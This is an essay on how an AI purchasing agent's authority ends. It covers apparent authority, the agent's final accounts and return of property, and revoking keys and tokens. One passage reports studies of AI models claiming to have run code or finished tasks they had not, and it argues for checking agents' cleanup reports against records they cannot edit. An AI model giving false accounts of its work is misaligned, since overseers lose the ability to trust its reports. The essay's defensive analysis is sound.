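When an order arrives at 02:00, nobody at the supplier reads it. The supplier's system checks the key, the stock and the credit limit, and then accepts the order. If apparent authority required a conscious belief, the supplier would lose its protection because it had automated its sales desk. That would be odd when statutes such as the Massachusetts one already let programs make contracts unattended. A similar Ohio provision (reproduced in the legal database Trellis) covers whether a contract can exist, but not what the supplier must believe about the buyer's authority.

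It makes more sense to look at the beliefs of the people who operate the system. When the supplier's managers approved the retailer's account, they decided to treat orders placed with its key as the retailer's. They held that belief before any order arrived, and the system applied it to each one. This fits the Restatement commentary in Wade, which places the relevant state of mind in "the person who observes or otherwise learns of the manifestation".

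UNCITRAL's drafters considered a similar rule for automated systems in general. Under that rule, a person's state of mind would have been inferred from the system's design and the circumstances in which the person put it into operation. The drafters left the rule out, partly because legal requirements vary so much between countries. Judges will have to decide which factors matter, so looking to the operator is a sensible but unsettled reading of the law.

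If the operator's beliefs count in the supplier's favour, the operator's knowledge must also count against the supplier. Under section 166 of the German code, the agent's knowledge is normally what counts, but a principal who gave the agent specific instructions cannot rely on the agent's ignorance of facts the principal knew. By analogy, a supplier whose account manager knows that automated ordering has ended should not be able to argue that nobody told its ordering system. The words "ought to have known" cover a supplier that provides an address for notices but never reads them.

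### The Saturday order

Suppose the retailer's purchasing manager opened the account on Monday, told the supplier that software would place the orders, and gave the agent the key. By Friday the supplier had filled five orders of between $2,000 and $4,000, two of them from the nightly job, and the retailer had paid for three. Nobody mentioned the Friday deadline. At 02:00 on Saturday the leftover job orders $3,000 of stock, and the supplier's system accepts. Applying agency law by analogy, a court could work through the order as follows:

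1. **Did the agent have actual authority?** No. The Restatement tests authority when the agent takes the action that has legal consequences, which here is the order, nine hours after the deadline. The retailer gains or loses nothing if a court looks instead at the moment when the agent created the job, because the agent never had authority to arrange orders for Saturday.
2. **Did the retailer do anything to suggest that the agent had authority?** Yes. The purchasing manager described the arrangement to the supplier, and the retailer paid for earlier orders.
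3. **Did the supplier's belief come from that conduct?** Yes, if the belief of the people who run its system counts.
4. **Was the belief still reasonable at 02:00?** Yes. The goods, price and hour all matched earlier orders, and nobody had given the supplier an end date. An order for $30,000, or for goods that the retailer had never bought, would be more doubtful. Kixmiller and Spencer's casebook quotes a treatise that denies protection for acts beyond the agent's former authority.
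5. **Does the supplier have to show that it relied on the order to its cost?** Not under the Restatement's definition. A court that followed the Ninth Circuit's instruction would want to see some detriment, such as goods packed or another buyer turned away.

The order therefore binds the retailer. If someone notices the order at 08:00 and cancels it before the supplier has done anything, the retailer has a reasonable argument that it isn't bound if the court requires detriment, but a poor one otherwise.

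The retailer can also worsen its position afterwards by ratifying the order. Under UNIDROIT's article 2.2.9, an unauthorised act that the principal ratifies has the same effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. Ratification needs no special form. In UNIDROIT's illustration, a buyer whose agent agreed to pay too much ratifies the purchase by paying the bill by bank transfer without objecting. If the retailer knows about the Saturday order and pays the invoice, it would lose any remaining defence. An automatic payment that nobody reviewed is weaker evidence of ratification, because the principal must have shown in some way that it intended to ratify.

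The instrument view leads to the same answer more quickly. Article 7 of UNCITRAL's model law attributes the order to the system's user. UNCITRAL's guide lists factors for identifying the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited and what the parties had done before. All of them indicate that the user is the retailer. Attribution does not require the user to know about each action.

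### A first-time supplier

Suppose the regular supplier is out of stock. The leftover job opens an account with a supplier that has never heard of the retailer, enters the retailer's name and address, and orders $3,000 of goods on credit.

Under the agency analogy, the new supplier has a weak claim to apparent authority because everything it knows came from the program. Its position is worse than that of Mrs Jones, who at least knew that the company used the collector. If the supplier has already shipped the goods, it could argue estoppel under section 2.05 of the Restatement. That section can make a person liable for carelessly causing someone else to believe that a transaction was on that person's account, if the believer justifiably changed position as a result. The supplier would have to argue that leaving the job running was careless and that relying on an unknown program was justified.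 The second point looks difficult to establish.

UNIDROIT's rules could help the supplier more, depending on how much authority the retailer originally gave the agent. If the agent could buy from anyone until Friday, article 2.2.10(1) appears to protect even a new supplier that had no reason to know the authority had ended. If the agent could buy only from the regular supplier, the order would have exceeded its authority even before Friday, and the new supplier would again be protected only if the retailer's conduct had led it to believe the agent was authorised.

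The instrument view doesn't require previous contact. The retailer deployed the system, controlled it and would benefit from the goods, so article 7 would probably attribute the order to the retailer. The retailer could dispute the consequences, but from a much worse position than under agency law.

A supplier that cannot establish apparent authority would normally have a claim against the agent. Under UNIDROIT's article 2.2.6, someone who acts without authority must put the third party in the position it would have been in if the authority had existed, unless the third party knew or ought to have known that it was missing. A program has no money to pay such a claim. This strengthens the case for protecting suppliers, but it also gives them a good reason to confirm a new automated customer with a person before shipping on credit.

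### A supplier told on Friday

In another version, the purchasing manager emails the regular supplier's account manager at 15:00 on Friday to say that automated ordering will end at 17:00. The account manager reads the message, but nobody disables the key, and the Saturday order goes through.

Under agency law the order does not bind the retailer, because the supplier knew that the authority had ended. The supplier could argue only weakly that a working key suggested the retailer had changed its mind, since the key had also worked before the email. The supplier could also have disabled the key or asked the retailer.

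The instrument view is less favourable to the retailer. Article 7 still attributes the order to it because, according to UNCITRAL's guide, attribution does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Under the model law's optional defence in article 8, the supplier cannot rely on an automated action if the retailer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the retailer did not expect it.

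The Friday email makes the supplier's knowledge easy to prove. But if the retailer's staff knew about the nightly job, they could reasonably have expected it to continue until somebody stopped it. A literal reading of article 8 could therefore let a supplier enforce an order it knew the retailer did not want.

A court would probably avoid this result. The guide states that article 7 is not meant to displace agency law, and it treats attribution as a step before the rules on liability. A court could also rely on ordinary contract law, since a supplier that has just read the Friday email could hardly understand the 02:00 message as a genuine offer to buy. Even so, the agency rule leads directly to the sensible answer, while the instrument view depends on other law to get there.

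A contract can settle the matter in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of terms for businesses that trade through automated systems, which the European Law Institute has not adopted. The terms let the parties list the systems they may use and define an "unexpected outcome". One definition covers any action outside the purposes stated in the contract. If the retailer's contract allowed automated orders only until Friday, the Saturday order would meet that definition. Under one version of the attribution term, the order would then bind the retailer unless it gave prompt notice disowning it.

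Removing the agent from the list of permitted systems could backfire, though. One of the draft's options makes a business that uses an unlisted system bear the legal effects of the system's actions and compensate the other side for losses. An optional addition removes the defence based on unexpected outcomes. If both applied, a retailer that removed the agent from the list but left its job running could be worse off than one that left the agent listed. The parties should state separately that an order received after the end date has no effect.

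### Notice that people and machines can act on

The retailer should notify every supplier that has dealt with the agent or heard about it from the retailer. Suppliers that have dealt with the agent should be in the order records, but those that have only heard about it may appear only in staff emails. If the retailer announced the agent on its website or on a trading platform, it should also announce there that the agent's authority has ended. At each supplier, the notice should reach both a person who manages the account and the system that accepts orders.

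UNIDROIT's comments allow either the principal or the agent to give notice, so an AI agent could send the notices itself as one of its last tasks. An agent's own statements cannot create apparent authority, but a supplier can hardly keep believing the agent is authorized after receiving a credible message from it saying that its authority has ended. The retailer should still check that the messages arrived, since the agent could crash before sending them.

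Notice works best when the retailer gives it at the start. If the purchasing manager had told the supplier on Monday that the agent could order only until 17:00 on Friday, the supplier could not reasonably have believed that the agent had authority after that. If the end date is unknown at the start, or the retailer revokes the authority early, the retailer should notify the supplier before the authority ends, early enough for the supplier to act. An email sent at 16:55 on Friday could lead to a dispute over whether the supplier ought to have known its contents by 02:00. Orders that arrive before the supplier knows, or ought to know, that the authority has ended can still bind the retailer.

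The form matters because a polite email may inform the account manager without stopping the ordering system. No source discussed here prescribes a standard machine-readable notice, but a useful one would contain at least:

- the retailer's account, the agent's name and an identifier for each key it used, without the secret key itself;
- the exact end time, with the time zone;
- the actions that must stop, and whether orders already accepted still stand;
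- some proof that the notice came from the retailer or its agent, so that a competitor cannot shut down its ordering;
- a request for confirmation that the supplier has received the notice and applied it.

The supplier's system should refuse any order placed after the end time, or hold it for a person to approve. Disabling the key is a valuable second barrier, but it does not replace the notice, because the agent may have another key or may email an order to a salesperson who still thinks it works for the retailer.

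## The final account and the return of property

A retailer that wants to notify every supplier and disable every key needs a list of them, and the AI agent may hold the only copy. Agency law addresses the same problem with human agents by requiring them to explain what they did and return what they hold.

### The duties and how long they last

Section 8.05 of the American Law Institute's Restatement forbids an agent to use the principal's property or confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's. Unless the parties agree otherwise, Section 8.12 also forbids the agent to make the principal's property look like its own or mix it with anyone else's, and requires it to keep and render accounts of what it receives and pays out for the principal.

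Commonwealth courts impose similar duties. In the Federal Court of Australia's *QBE Insurance (Australia) Limited v Martin Insurance Agencies Pty Ltd* (2018), an insurer alleged that its former agent had failed to pass on about $2.3 million in premiums. The judge ordered the agent to produce its paper and electronic records relating to the claims within a month, even though the agency had ended eleven months earlier and the insurer had not specifically claimed its documents. He relied on a standard textbook, *Bowstead and Reynolds on Agency*, under which an agent must be "constantly ready with correct accounts" and must produce documents about the principal's affairs, including emails, on request.

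In the High Court case *Tuke v JD Classics Ltd* (2018), a collector claimed that a dealer had sold 18 classic cars as his agent, while the dealer said it had bought nearly all of them itself. The dealer accepted that, if it had been his agent, it owed him the documents for each car, an account, and any sum the account showed to be due.

Some duties end with the agency. Under section 8.04 of the Restatement, an agent must not compete with the principal "throughout the duration of" the relationship, so a former agent may start a rival business. The former agent still may not use the principal's secrets in that business, because section 8.05 has no such time limit. The duty to produce records also continues, as judges explained in two English cases.

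### Yasuda and Fairstar

*Yasuda Fire & Marine Insurance Co of Europe Ltd v Orion Marine* (Colman, 1995) concerns two associated companies that wrote insurance as Yasuda's agents. They stopped taking new business at the end of 1991 but kept authority to manage the run-off, the remaining work on existing policies. The agents owned the records, but their contracts let Yasuda inspect and copy them, which the agents later refused to allow. According to i-law's report of the case (1995), the court had to decide whether Yasuda's inherent right to inspect survived the end of the contract.

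Mr Justice Colman held that the principal's right to the records survived the end of the agency. The right comes from the agency relationship itself, so it does not depend on a contract term, and it covers computer records as well as paper. He reasoned that because an agent can commit its principal to deals with outsiders, the principal needs the records to know what it owes and what others owe it, and still needs them after the agency ends.

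A later case shows that an agent cannot escape the duty by keeping poor files. The administrator of a dead Saudi minister's estate asked two London companies for records of the investments they had handled. The companies denied being the minister's agents and pointed out that they had no written contract with him and no client file. At an early hearing, reported in the High Court's *Khouj v Acropolis Capital Partners Ltd & Anor* (2015), the judge remarked that the minister could have been a client even without a file. The administrator eventually won. New Law Journal's *Fiduciary duty* (2016) reports that the court declared that the companies had to account, keep proper records and supply documents on request. Law Journals notes that the court considered *Yasuda* on whether the duty outlasts the agency.

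*Fairstar* concerned records on a former agent's own computer. Mr Adkins had been chief executive of Fairstar, a shipping company, but was not its employee. Mondaq's *Fairstar Heavy Transport NV v Adkins and Claranet Limited* explains that emails sent to him at Fairstar went automatically to his private address and then disappeared from the company's server. After a hostile takeover, Fairstar wanted to see the emails. His contract required disputes to go to the Dutch courts, so in England Fairstar claimed only that it owned the emails' content. The trial judge rejected the claim because he did not regard information as property.

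The Court of Appeal found that Fairstar could inspect and copy the business emails on the computer of Adkins, its former agent. A principal can generally require an agent to produce documents about the principal's affairs, however they are stored, and the duty to produce them continues after the agency ends. The court did not decide who owned the content of the emails. According to Inforrm's *Fairstar Heavy Transport NV v Adkins* (2013), Lord Justice Mummery called the property question "a distraction".

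This reasoning suits AI agents because most of what they leave behind is information on somebody's server. A retailer whose software supplier is legally its agent would not have to prove it owns the notes the software saved. But the remedy depends on an agency relationship, and Arcari (2013), in *Email*, warns that there may not be one. She recommends writing a right of access into the contract and keeping backups. A retailer that rents an AI agent should do both, because the supplier may well deny being the retailer's agent.

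### What German law adds, and what an agent may keep

Under section 666 of the German Civil Code, someone who carries out a task for another must give the necessary information, report progress on request, and render an account when the task is done. Section 667 requires them to hand over everything they received for the task or obtained by doing it. These sections govern unpaid work, but section 675 extends them to most paid contracts for managing another person's affairs. For cleanup, section 667 is clearer than the English right to inspect. An unspent balance or a newly issued key is something obtained by doing the task, so the firm running the agent would have to hand it over.

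An agent's own papers are harder to classify. In the *Equitas* litigation, an agent argued that a principal could not ask for its ledgers. The Law Gazette reports that the court required copies of the parts that recorded transactions carried out for the principal. According to *Equitas Ltd and Another v Horace Holman and Company Ltd* (2007), the agent must also return any originals relating to those transactions that it has kept or removed. Some trades have different rules. Independent insurance agents in the United States generally own their "expirations", the records of when customers' policies fall due for renewal, unless a contract provides otherwise (IA Magazine, 2024). An AI supplier could make a similar claim to its general software and methods, but a claim to one customer's stock figures would be much harder to justify.

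An unpaid agent can sometimes keep property until the principal pays. At common law this right is called a lien. The agent must generally possess the property lawfully, the debt must arise from the agency, and the contract can exclude the right. Section 273 of the German Civil Code is broader and lets people withhold what they owe until the other side meets a due obligation from the same relationship. The common-law right is of little use for data. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a firm that managed a publisher's subscriber database refused to release it until the publisher paid the firm's fees. The English Court of Appeal held that no common-law lien could exist over a database, because a lien requires physical possession. An unpaid supplier should still provide the account, since without it neither side can work out what is due.

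### What an AI agent may be holding

A software firm that is legally the retailer's agent must return any property its AI agent holds. A retailer that runs the AI agent itself only has to find that property, but the same kinds of property need attention in both cases.

Copied data is the most obvious property an agent leaves behind. Moving the stock records may leave a full copy on the rented disk. A human agent can return a ledger by handing it over, but sending back a file leaves a copy with the sender. The nearest equivalent is to send the retailer any data it lacks and then delete the copy on the disk.

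Many AI agents also keep a memory, a store of notes saved from one session for use in later ones. The notes might include the supplier's discounts or the names of staff who approve payments. If the software firm mixes several retailers' notes in one store, it may be unable to export one retailer's notes without exposing another's. Some systems also store text as embeddings, long lists of numbers that let a program search by meaning but that a retailer can't read. For reinsurance brokers, the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* require access to records "in a form usable by the insurer", and a contract for an AI agent could borrow that wording.

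The firm may want to use the notes to improve its product. Under section 8.05 that would be a use for its own purposes, so the firm would need the retailer's consent. Section 8.06 makes consent effective only if the firm acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses the facts that would reasonably affect the retailer's decision. The consent must also cover either a specific act or a type of act that can be expected in the ordinary course. A vague sentence in the standard terms might not meet that last requirement.

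Files that the agent generated, such as migration scripts and error reports, may matter in a later lawsuit. *High Court finds agency relationship and 'control' for purposes of disclosure* (Hemming, 2021) describes a decision that a principal had to disclose relevant documents created by its negotiating agent, because they were within the principal's control. But *High Court underlines need to consider scope of agency* (Mondaq) covers a case in which documents at another organisation were not in a company's control, even though two people acting for the company could access them there. A retailer should therefore collect the agent's files while it can, and should not assume that it can obtain a model provider's internal logs later.

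Prepaid credit is money, so the final account should state the balance and whether the seller refunds it. The account should identify each key the agent created but leave out the secret, because including it would make the account another copy of the key.

### The retailer's final account

The table continues the invented example and adds the agent's notes and files, $100 of credit that the retailer bought from a data-conversion service, and a timed-out request for a second machine. The agent draws up the account at 17:00 on Friday.

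| Item | Identifier | Who pays | Current state | Proposed outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock orders | Orders 1 to 5 | Retailer: $14,600 in total | $8,900 paid, $5,700 owing | Retailer checks and pays the rest | Supplier's order list; bank records |
| Supplier key | Ends in 7Q2F | Nobody | Live, no expiry | Disable | Supplier's key list; a refused test request |
| Nightly reorder job | reorder-0200 | Retailer, through its orders | Next run 02:00 Saturday | Delete before then | Scheduler's job list |
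| Rented machine | vm-31 | Retailer: $0.80 an hour | Running since Wednesday 09:00; $44.80 so far | Save files, then delete | Provider's inventory and bill |
| 500 GB disk | disk-31 | Retailer: $50 a month | Holds a copy of the stock records | Check the new database, then delete | Matching record counts; provider's inventory |
| Software trial | Account T-88 | Nobody yet; then retailer, $49 a month | Converts in 14 days | Cancel | Seller's confirmation |
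| Subagent's token | Token 5E1 | Nobody | Live until 17:50 | Stop the subagent and cancel the token | Token issuer's log |
| Agent's notes | ops-memory | Retailer, through storage | 42 entries, some with supplier discounts | Export, then delete | Retailer's copy; a failed read of the old store |
| Scripts and error report | Folder M-4 | Retailer, through storage | Complete | Move to retailer's archive | File list in the archive |
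| Prepaid credit | Account C-19 | Retailer: $100 paid | $38 unspent | Ask for a refund | Service's balance statement |
| Second machine | Request R-7 | Retailer, if it exists | Unknown; the request timed out | Search for it and delete it | Provider's inventory |

The last line may be the most useful, because an agent that lists only what it can confirm it created would leave out the second machine. The agent's authority ended at 17:00, so somebody must decide who may carry out the proposed outcomes.

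### Why the agent's own report is not enough

Courts have long refused to take an agent's word that everything is settled. In Counsel Stack's *Whitman v. Keiley*, a New York case from 1901, a man who had managed a woman's property said he had settled with her. The court saw no good reason to excuse him from showing that the settlement was fair and properly based. In *Manley v. Bonnel* (1882), the Superior Court of New York City said that a principal has a right to see the agent's books "without an order of the court".

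AI models sometimes report work they have not done. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce, in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, described an OpenAI model that repeatedly claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. When OpenAI announced GPT-5 that August, it said that 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses were deceptive in conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. One of its concerns was models lying about having completed a task. Newer models have replaced both models, and neither study measured cleanup reports, so these figures do not show how often a current agent would wrongly claim to have deleted a disk.

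Even a low error rate matters in a long list. If each of the eleven lines in the retailer's account had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.98<sup>11</sup>, or about 20%. Some of those errors could be innocent, because an agent may no longer have the early part of a long task in its working text, or may never have learned what a subagent created.

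An outside check should use records that the agent cannot edit. Suppose B is the provider's list of resources before the task, A is the list afterwards, and R is the list of resources the agent reports as still live. If a resource is in A but not in B or R, it is new and the agent may have left it out of its report. If a resource is in R but not in A, it has been deleted or never existed. If the agent reports deleting something that still appears in A, the report is false or the deletion has not yet taken effect. Other people may also have created resources during the task, so the comparison works much better if the system attaches a task number to everything the agent creates.

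The checker also needs a log of the agent's tool calls, recorded by software other than the agent. A provider's inventory covers only the accounts that somebody thinks to examine, and the software trial is with a different company. The log would show the trial sign-up and the request for the second machine, but only the inventory could show whether that machine exists.

Deletion of data is harder to verify. A checker can try to open the old file and confirm that the disk is gone, but can't prove that no other copy exists. The account should therefore list the copies the agent knows about, including backups, and give the date each backup will expire.

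### Deleting data and keeping records

The strongest argument for deletion is that data nobody holds cannot leak or be misused. Deletion is better protection than a former agent's promise to respect section 8.05. Agent logs are a particular risk because they may contain passwords and customers' details that happened to appear on a page the agent read. If the records concern identifiable people, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also allows an organisation to keep them only for as long as its purpose requires.

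Keeping records matters because people may need them long after the task, to recover money or contest a decision. *Salim Moosa & Ors v Karim Issa Mawji* (2024), a High Court case, concerned property dealings that went back over twenty years. The judge found the documentary record "very thin" and had to rely heavily on witnesses, several of whom struggled to remember dates. One of the companies that had managed the properties was dissolved in 2012. A right to inspect records is also of little use once they are gone. In the Fairstar dispute, the company had obtained an urgent order to stop Adkins from deleting emails, according to *Fairstar Heavy Transport Nv v Adkins and Another* (2012). The GDPR's right to erasure also has an exception for data that an organisation needs for legal claims.

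In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues more broadly for keeping records. He uses "AI debris" for the institutional, social and technical remnants that keep affecting an organisation after it withdraws an AI system. The six kinds are lost trust, responsibility that nobody owns, lost staff skills, contaminated data, work routines built around the system, and harm to people that nobody has put right. Under his protocol for retiring a system, the organisation first defines what triggers the withdrawal. It then freezes the "decision footprint", meaning the system's outputs, decision logs, alerts and data snapshots, along with a timeline from each decision to the resulting action.

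Frimpong's stronger example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, after the system's withdrawal, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress. The case is good evidence that the consequences of automated decisions outlast the system, but it doesn't show that Frimpong's protocol would have helped, and nobody has tested the protocol. His other example, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, is weaker because, as he acknowledges, there is no public evidence of how it affected later hiring.

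The full thirteen-step protocol would be excessive for one week of stock ordering, but the idea of contaminated data still applies. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly marked 300 products as discontinued while moving the records. Deleting the agent and its disk would leave those marks in the new database, and the products would stop being reordered. The final account should therefore list the records the agent changed as well as the things it created.

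In most cases the retailer can separate the decision record from the working data. If the agent ordered 400 lamps because stock had fallen to 12, the retailer can keep the order, the time, the instruction and the stock figure, and delete the duplicate database. It should remove secrets from the log and set a date for deleting what remains. It could also keep a hash of the deleted database, which is a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. The retailer could later use the hash to check whether a surviving copy is identical, but could not recreate the data from it.

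This separation is harder when a model based its choice on a long mixture of documents, some containing personal details. Running the model again may not reproduce the choice, and the provider may have withdrawn that version. For decisions that affect people's jobs, benefits or credit, it is better to keep the full record under restricted access for as long as those people can challenge the outcome, though routine stock orders do not justify keeping so much.

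Frimpong also expects few organisations to document their own failures voluntarily, because doing so produces the evidence most likely to be used against them. He proposes that regulators or large customers require the records, with some legal protection for candid disclosure. A retailer that rents its AI agent can protect itself more simply, with a contract that requires the software firm to deliver the decision record before it deletes anything or receives its last payment.

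## Revoking keys, tokens and accounts

The retailer's final account includes a proposal to disable the supplier key and cancel the subagent's token. Both steps are revocation in the technical sense, and neither happens just because the agent's legal authority ends. How soon a credential stops working depends mainly on what the receiving service checks before accepting it.

### What happens to each kind of credential

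An API key is the simplest case because the provider normally checks each incoming key against a list of valid keys, so new requests fail almost immediately once somebody disables it. Getting somebody to disable it is harder, since each provider has its own page or command and the person cleaning up must know which provider issued the key. After the key is disabled, a session that the agent opened with it may also continue if the service checks credentials only at sign-in. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that some organisations can revoke a credential immediately but need more time to end the agent's session.

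Access tokens come in two main designs. Some are reference numbers, and the service must check with the issuer to find out what each one permits, so the issuer can revoke a token by changing its own records. Others are self-contained and carry their permissions, expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. The service can check these locally, which is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but the check cannot reveal a later revocation. As API Evangelist (2026) explains, the signature proves that the issuer granted the permissions, but not that it still wants them honoured. A self-contained token therefore works until it expires, even if an administrator has disabled the account behind it.

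A program sends a refresh token only to the issuer, so the issuer can start refusing it immediately. This stops the program from getting new access tokens, but may not affect those it already has. Revoking only the access token is worse, because the program can use the refresh token to get a replacement within seconds.

An administrator can disable a service account, which stops it from signing in or obtaining new tokens, or delete its keys one at a time. Self-contained tokens issued earlier may still work after either step.

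### What a successful response proves

OAuth is a widely used set of rules that lets a program use someone's account at another service without knowing the password. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, set out the standard way to cancel its tokens, also known as RFC 7009. It works as follows:

1. The program that holds the token, called the client, sends it to the issuer's revocation address and identifies itself.
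2. The issuer checks the client's identity and whether the token belongs to that client. If either check fails, it refuses the request.
3. The issuer invalidates the token.
4. The issuer replies with code 200, the web's usual code for success.

Issuers must support revocation for refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends it for access tokens. When a client revokes a refresh token, an issuer that can revoke access tokens should also cancel every access token from the same grant. When a client revokes an access token, the issuer may leave the refresh token active. A cleanup program should therefore always ask the issuer to revoke the refresh token, and the access token too if the issuer supports it.

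The success code does not prove that a token was revoked, because the issuer also returns it for a token that is already invalid. Lodderstedt and colleagues reason that the client could do nothing useful with an error and that an invalid token needs no further action. But if a cleanup script drops the last character of a token, the issuer finds no such token and reports success, while the real one remains valid.

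Even when a client submits the right token for revocation, the change may reach some of the issuer's servers later than others, and it may never reach a service that checks self-contained tokens locally. If the issuer replies with code 503 (temporarily unavailable), the client must assume that the token still exists and can try again later. If an agent shuts down without retrying, it will leave the token behind.

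The rule that the token must belong to the client also limits who can cancel it. If a software firm's agent obtained the token, the retailer's staff cannot use this procedure, although the issuer may let them withdraw the permission through their account settings. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for a security tool or an identity provider to ask an issuer to cancel all of a user's tokens and make the user sign in again. That would help after a break-in or when an employee leaves, but it is unsuitable for ending one task because the user's other programs would lose their tokens too.

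*OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes a procedure that lets a service check a token with its issuer. The issuer returns whether the token is active, what it permits, who authorised it and which client received it. If the service checks the token before every request, a revocation takes effect at the next one. Every request then depends on the issuer, so a service may save the response and reuse it. If it does so for five minutes, it may accept a revoked token for up to five minutes.

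Introspection is also a better check on a cleanup than a 200 response code, because it reports the token's current state in the issuer's records. The strongest simple test is to try the old credential on a harmless request at the service itself, then repeat it after any saved answers have expired.

### Pushing a revocation to other services

An issuer can also notify services of a revocation without waiting for them to check. Two related standards, the Shared Signals Framework and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), define security events, such as the end of a session, and ways to deliver them. The sender can push each event to a receiver, or the receiver can collect it.

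A revocation signal can arrive safely and still have no effect. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system with eight gateways, programs that admit or refuse an agent's tool calls. Each gateway kept a saved copy of the agent's permission. Two receivers accepted revocation signals, and each was meant to pass them to four of the gateways. The researchers blocked only the path between the second receiver and its gateways. They then revoked the permission and sent 225 calls that would each change a file or a database.

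The second receiver acknowledged and stored the signal, but its four gateways admitted all 112 calls assigned to them, and every call made its change. In normal runs, and after the researchers restored the path, none of the 225 calls succeeded. The result was the same in all 30 rounds on each of two separately built sets of 16 machines. The researchers had fixed in advance how many calls each gateway would receive, so the proportion that got through, just under half, does not indicate how often signals fail in practice.

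Another experiment used an agent that chose its own calls on ten tasks, with two runs of each task per condition. When the signal reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the signal stopped at the receiver, 344 later calls went through and made 145 changes.

Liu and colleagues argue that a revocation is complete only when the issuer has recorded it, every gateway has confirmed enforcing it, and independent observation has found no forbidden effects during a set period. Records that stop at the receiver can't show whether the gateways are enforcing the revocation. However, their test covers only the gateways and calls that somebody listed beforehand. The retailer should ask the supplier to confirm that every system that accepts the key now refuses it, because confirmation that the message arrived is much weaker evidence.

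### How long a revoked credential can keep working

The exposure window is the time during which a credential still works after it should have stopped. For a token that the service checks locally:

exposure window = (expiry time − revocation time) + clock tolerance

Clock tolerance is the extra time, from seconds to a few minutes, that a service may allow because computers' clocks disagree. If the retailer revokes the subagent's token at 17:00 on Friday, with 50 minutes left before it expires, the token can still work until 17:50, or until 17:52 at a service that allows two extra minutes.

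The table gives the window for other arrangements. The saved answer and the signalling delay are invented.

| Credential | What limits the window | If the retailer acts at 17:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Token checked locally | Remaining lifetime plus clock tolerance | Works until 17:50, plus tolerance |
| Token looked up at the issuer | How long the service saves the answer | Works until 17:05 at the latest, with a five-minute saved answer |
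| Token with pushed revocation | Signalling delay, or expiry if the signal fails | Works until 17:00:20 with a 20-second delay; until 17:50, plus tolerance, if the signal fails |
| Access token revoked, refresh token left live | The refresh token's expiry, if it has one, plus the life of the last access token | May continue for months |
| API key with no expiry, left alone | Nothing | Works until somebody disables it |

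Disabling the supplier key would take effect quickly, so nearly all of its exposure comes from the delay before anyone disables it. If the retailer doesn't remember the key until 09:00 on Monday, the key will have worked for 64 hours after the agent's authority ended, long enough for three runs of the nightly reorder job.

Shorter lifetimes reduce how long a token keeps working after access is revoked. If the revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life, the average time remaining is half the lifetime, which is 30 minutes for an hour-long token and two and a half minutes for a five-minute one. But shorter tokens must be renewed more often. A task that lasts 100 hours needs 100 hour-long tokens or 1,200 five-minute ones. If the issuer is offline for ten minutes, every program with a five-minute token will stop because it can't renew, compared with about one in six programs with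 hour-long tokens.

An agent on a long task needs a longer-lived credential, such as a refresh token or service-account key, to renew its access token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that refreshing tokens for such tasks must not undermine the principle of giving the agent only the access it needs. Whoever ends the agent's access must also revoke the longer-lived credential, or the agent can keep replacing its short-lived access tokens as they expire.

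Engineers have an understandable reason to choose long credential lifetimes, because credentials that end too early can disrupt services. Atwell (2026) reports in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* that 38% of people surveyed said credential problems, such as expiry or revocation, had disrupted or delayed services at their companies. One network administrator described a major outage after an AI agent used an expired credential and nobody noticed. Still, it makes sense to give shorter lifetimes to tokens that could do more damage. A token for reading stock levels might last an hour, while one for placing orders might last a few minutes or be checked afresh at each use.

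### Removing the identity

Suppose the retailer's agent used a service account called "stock-mover" to reach the old and new databases. If an administrator deletes the account's only key, the account keeps all its permissions, and anyone who can issue keys for it can create another. If the administrator deletes the whole account, its name may remain on the access lists that individual databases and file stores keep of who may use them. The leftover entry is often harmless, but if a database matches accounts by name, a later account called "stock-mover" could gain the old one's access. Systems that match accounts by a permanent internal number avoid this problem.

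A careful removal would follow this order:

1. Disable the account, so that it cannot obtain anything new.
2. Revoke its keys and refresh tokens, and end its open sessions.
3. Push a revocation for its remaining access tokens, or wait for them to expire.
4. Remove the account from groups and access lists.
5. Delete the account once it is clear that no other program needs it.

Disabling the account first is useful because the administrator can reverse it. If the payroll program stops on Saturday because it was also using "stock-mover", the administrator can re-enable the account and give payroll its own identity. These steps don't affect the separate accounts that the supplier and the seller of the software trial keep for the retailer.

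Sometimes an agent has no separate identity to remove. According to Help Net Security, some AI tools connect through an employee's work account and inherit permissions the employee has built up over years. Disabling that account would lock out the employee as well as the agent. South recommends that agents stop impersonating users and instead present proof of a limited, delegated permission that identifies them as agents.

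Another option is to keep the credential away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials and makes approved calls for the agent. The retailer could then cut the agent off at the intermediary without worrying that the agent had saved the supplier key in its notes or passed it to subagents. Somebody would still have to disable the key once no program needed it.

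### Subagents with more than one source of authority

Revoking an agent's credential does not always disable the credentials derived from it. If the agent gave a subagent a copy of its key, disabling that key cuts off both. If the two hold tokens from the same OAuth grant, revoking the refresh token should cancel both agents' tokens where the issuer supports this, subject to the delays above. If the agent used its access to create a new key, the provider normally records that key separately, and it keeps working after the original is revoked.

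The choice is harder when several agents share a subagent. Suppose the retailer also has an accounts agent, and both it and the stock agent use a subagent that checks prices. The price checker passes some questions to a freight agent that another company runs. Authority then flows along these routes:

- retailer → stock agent → price checker → freight agent
- retailer → accounts agent → price checker → freight agent

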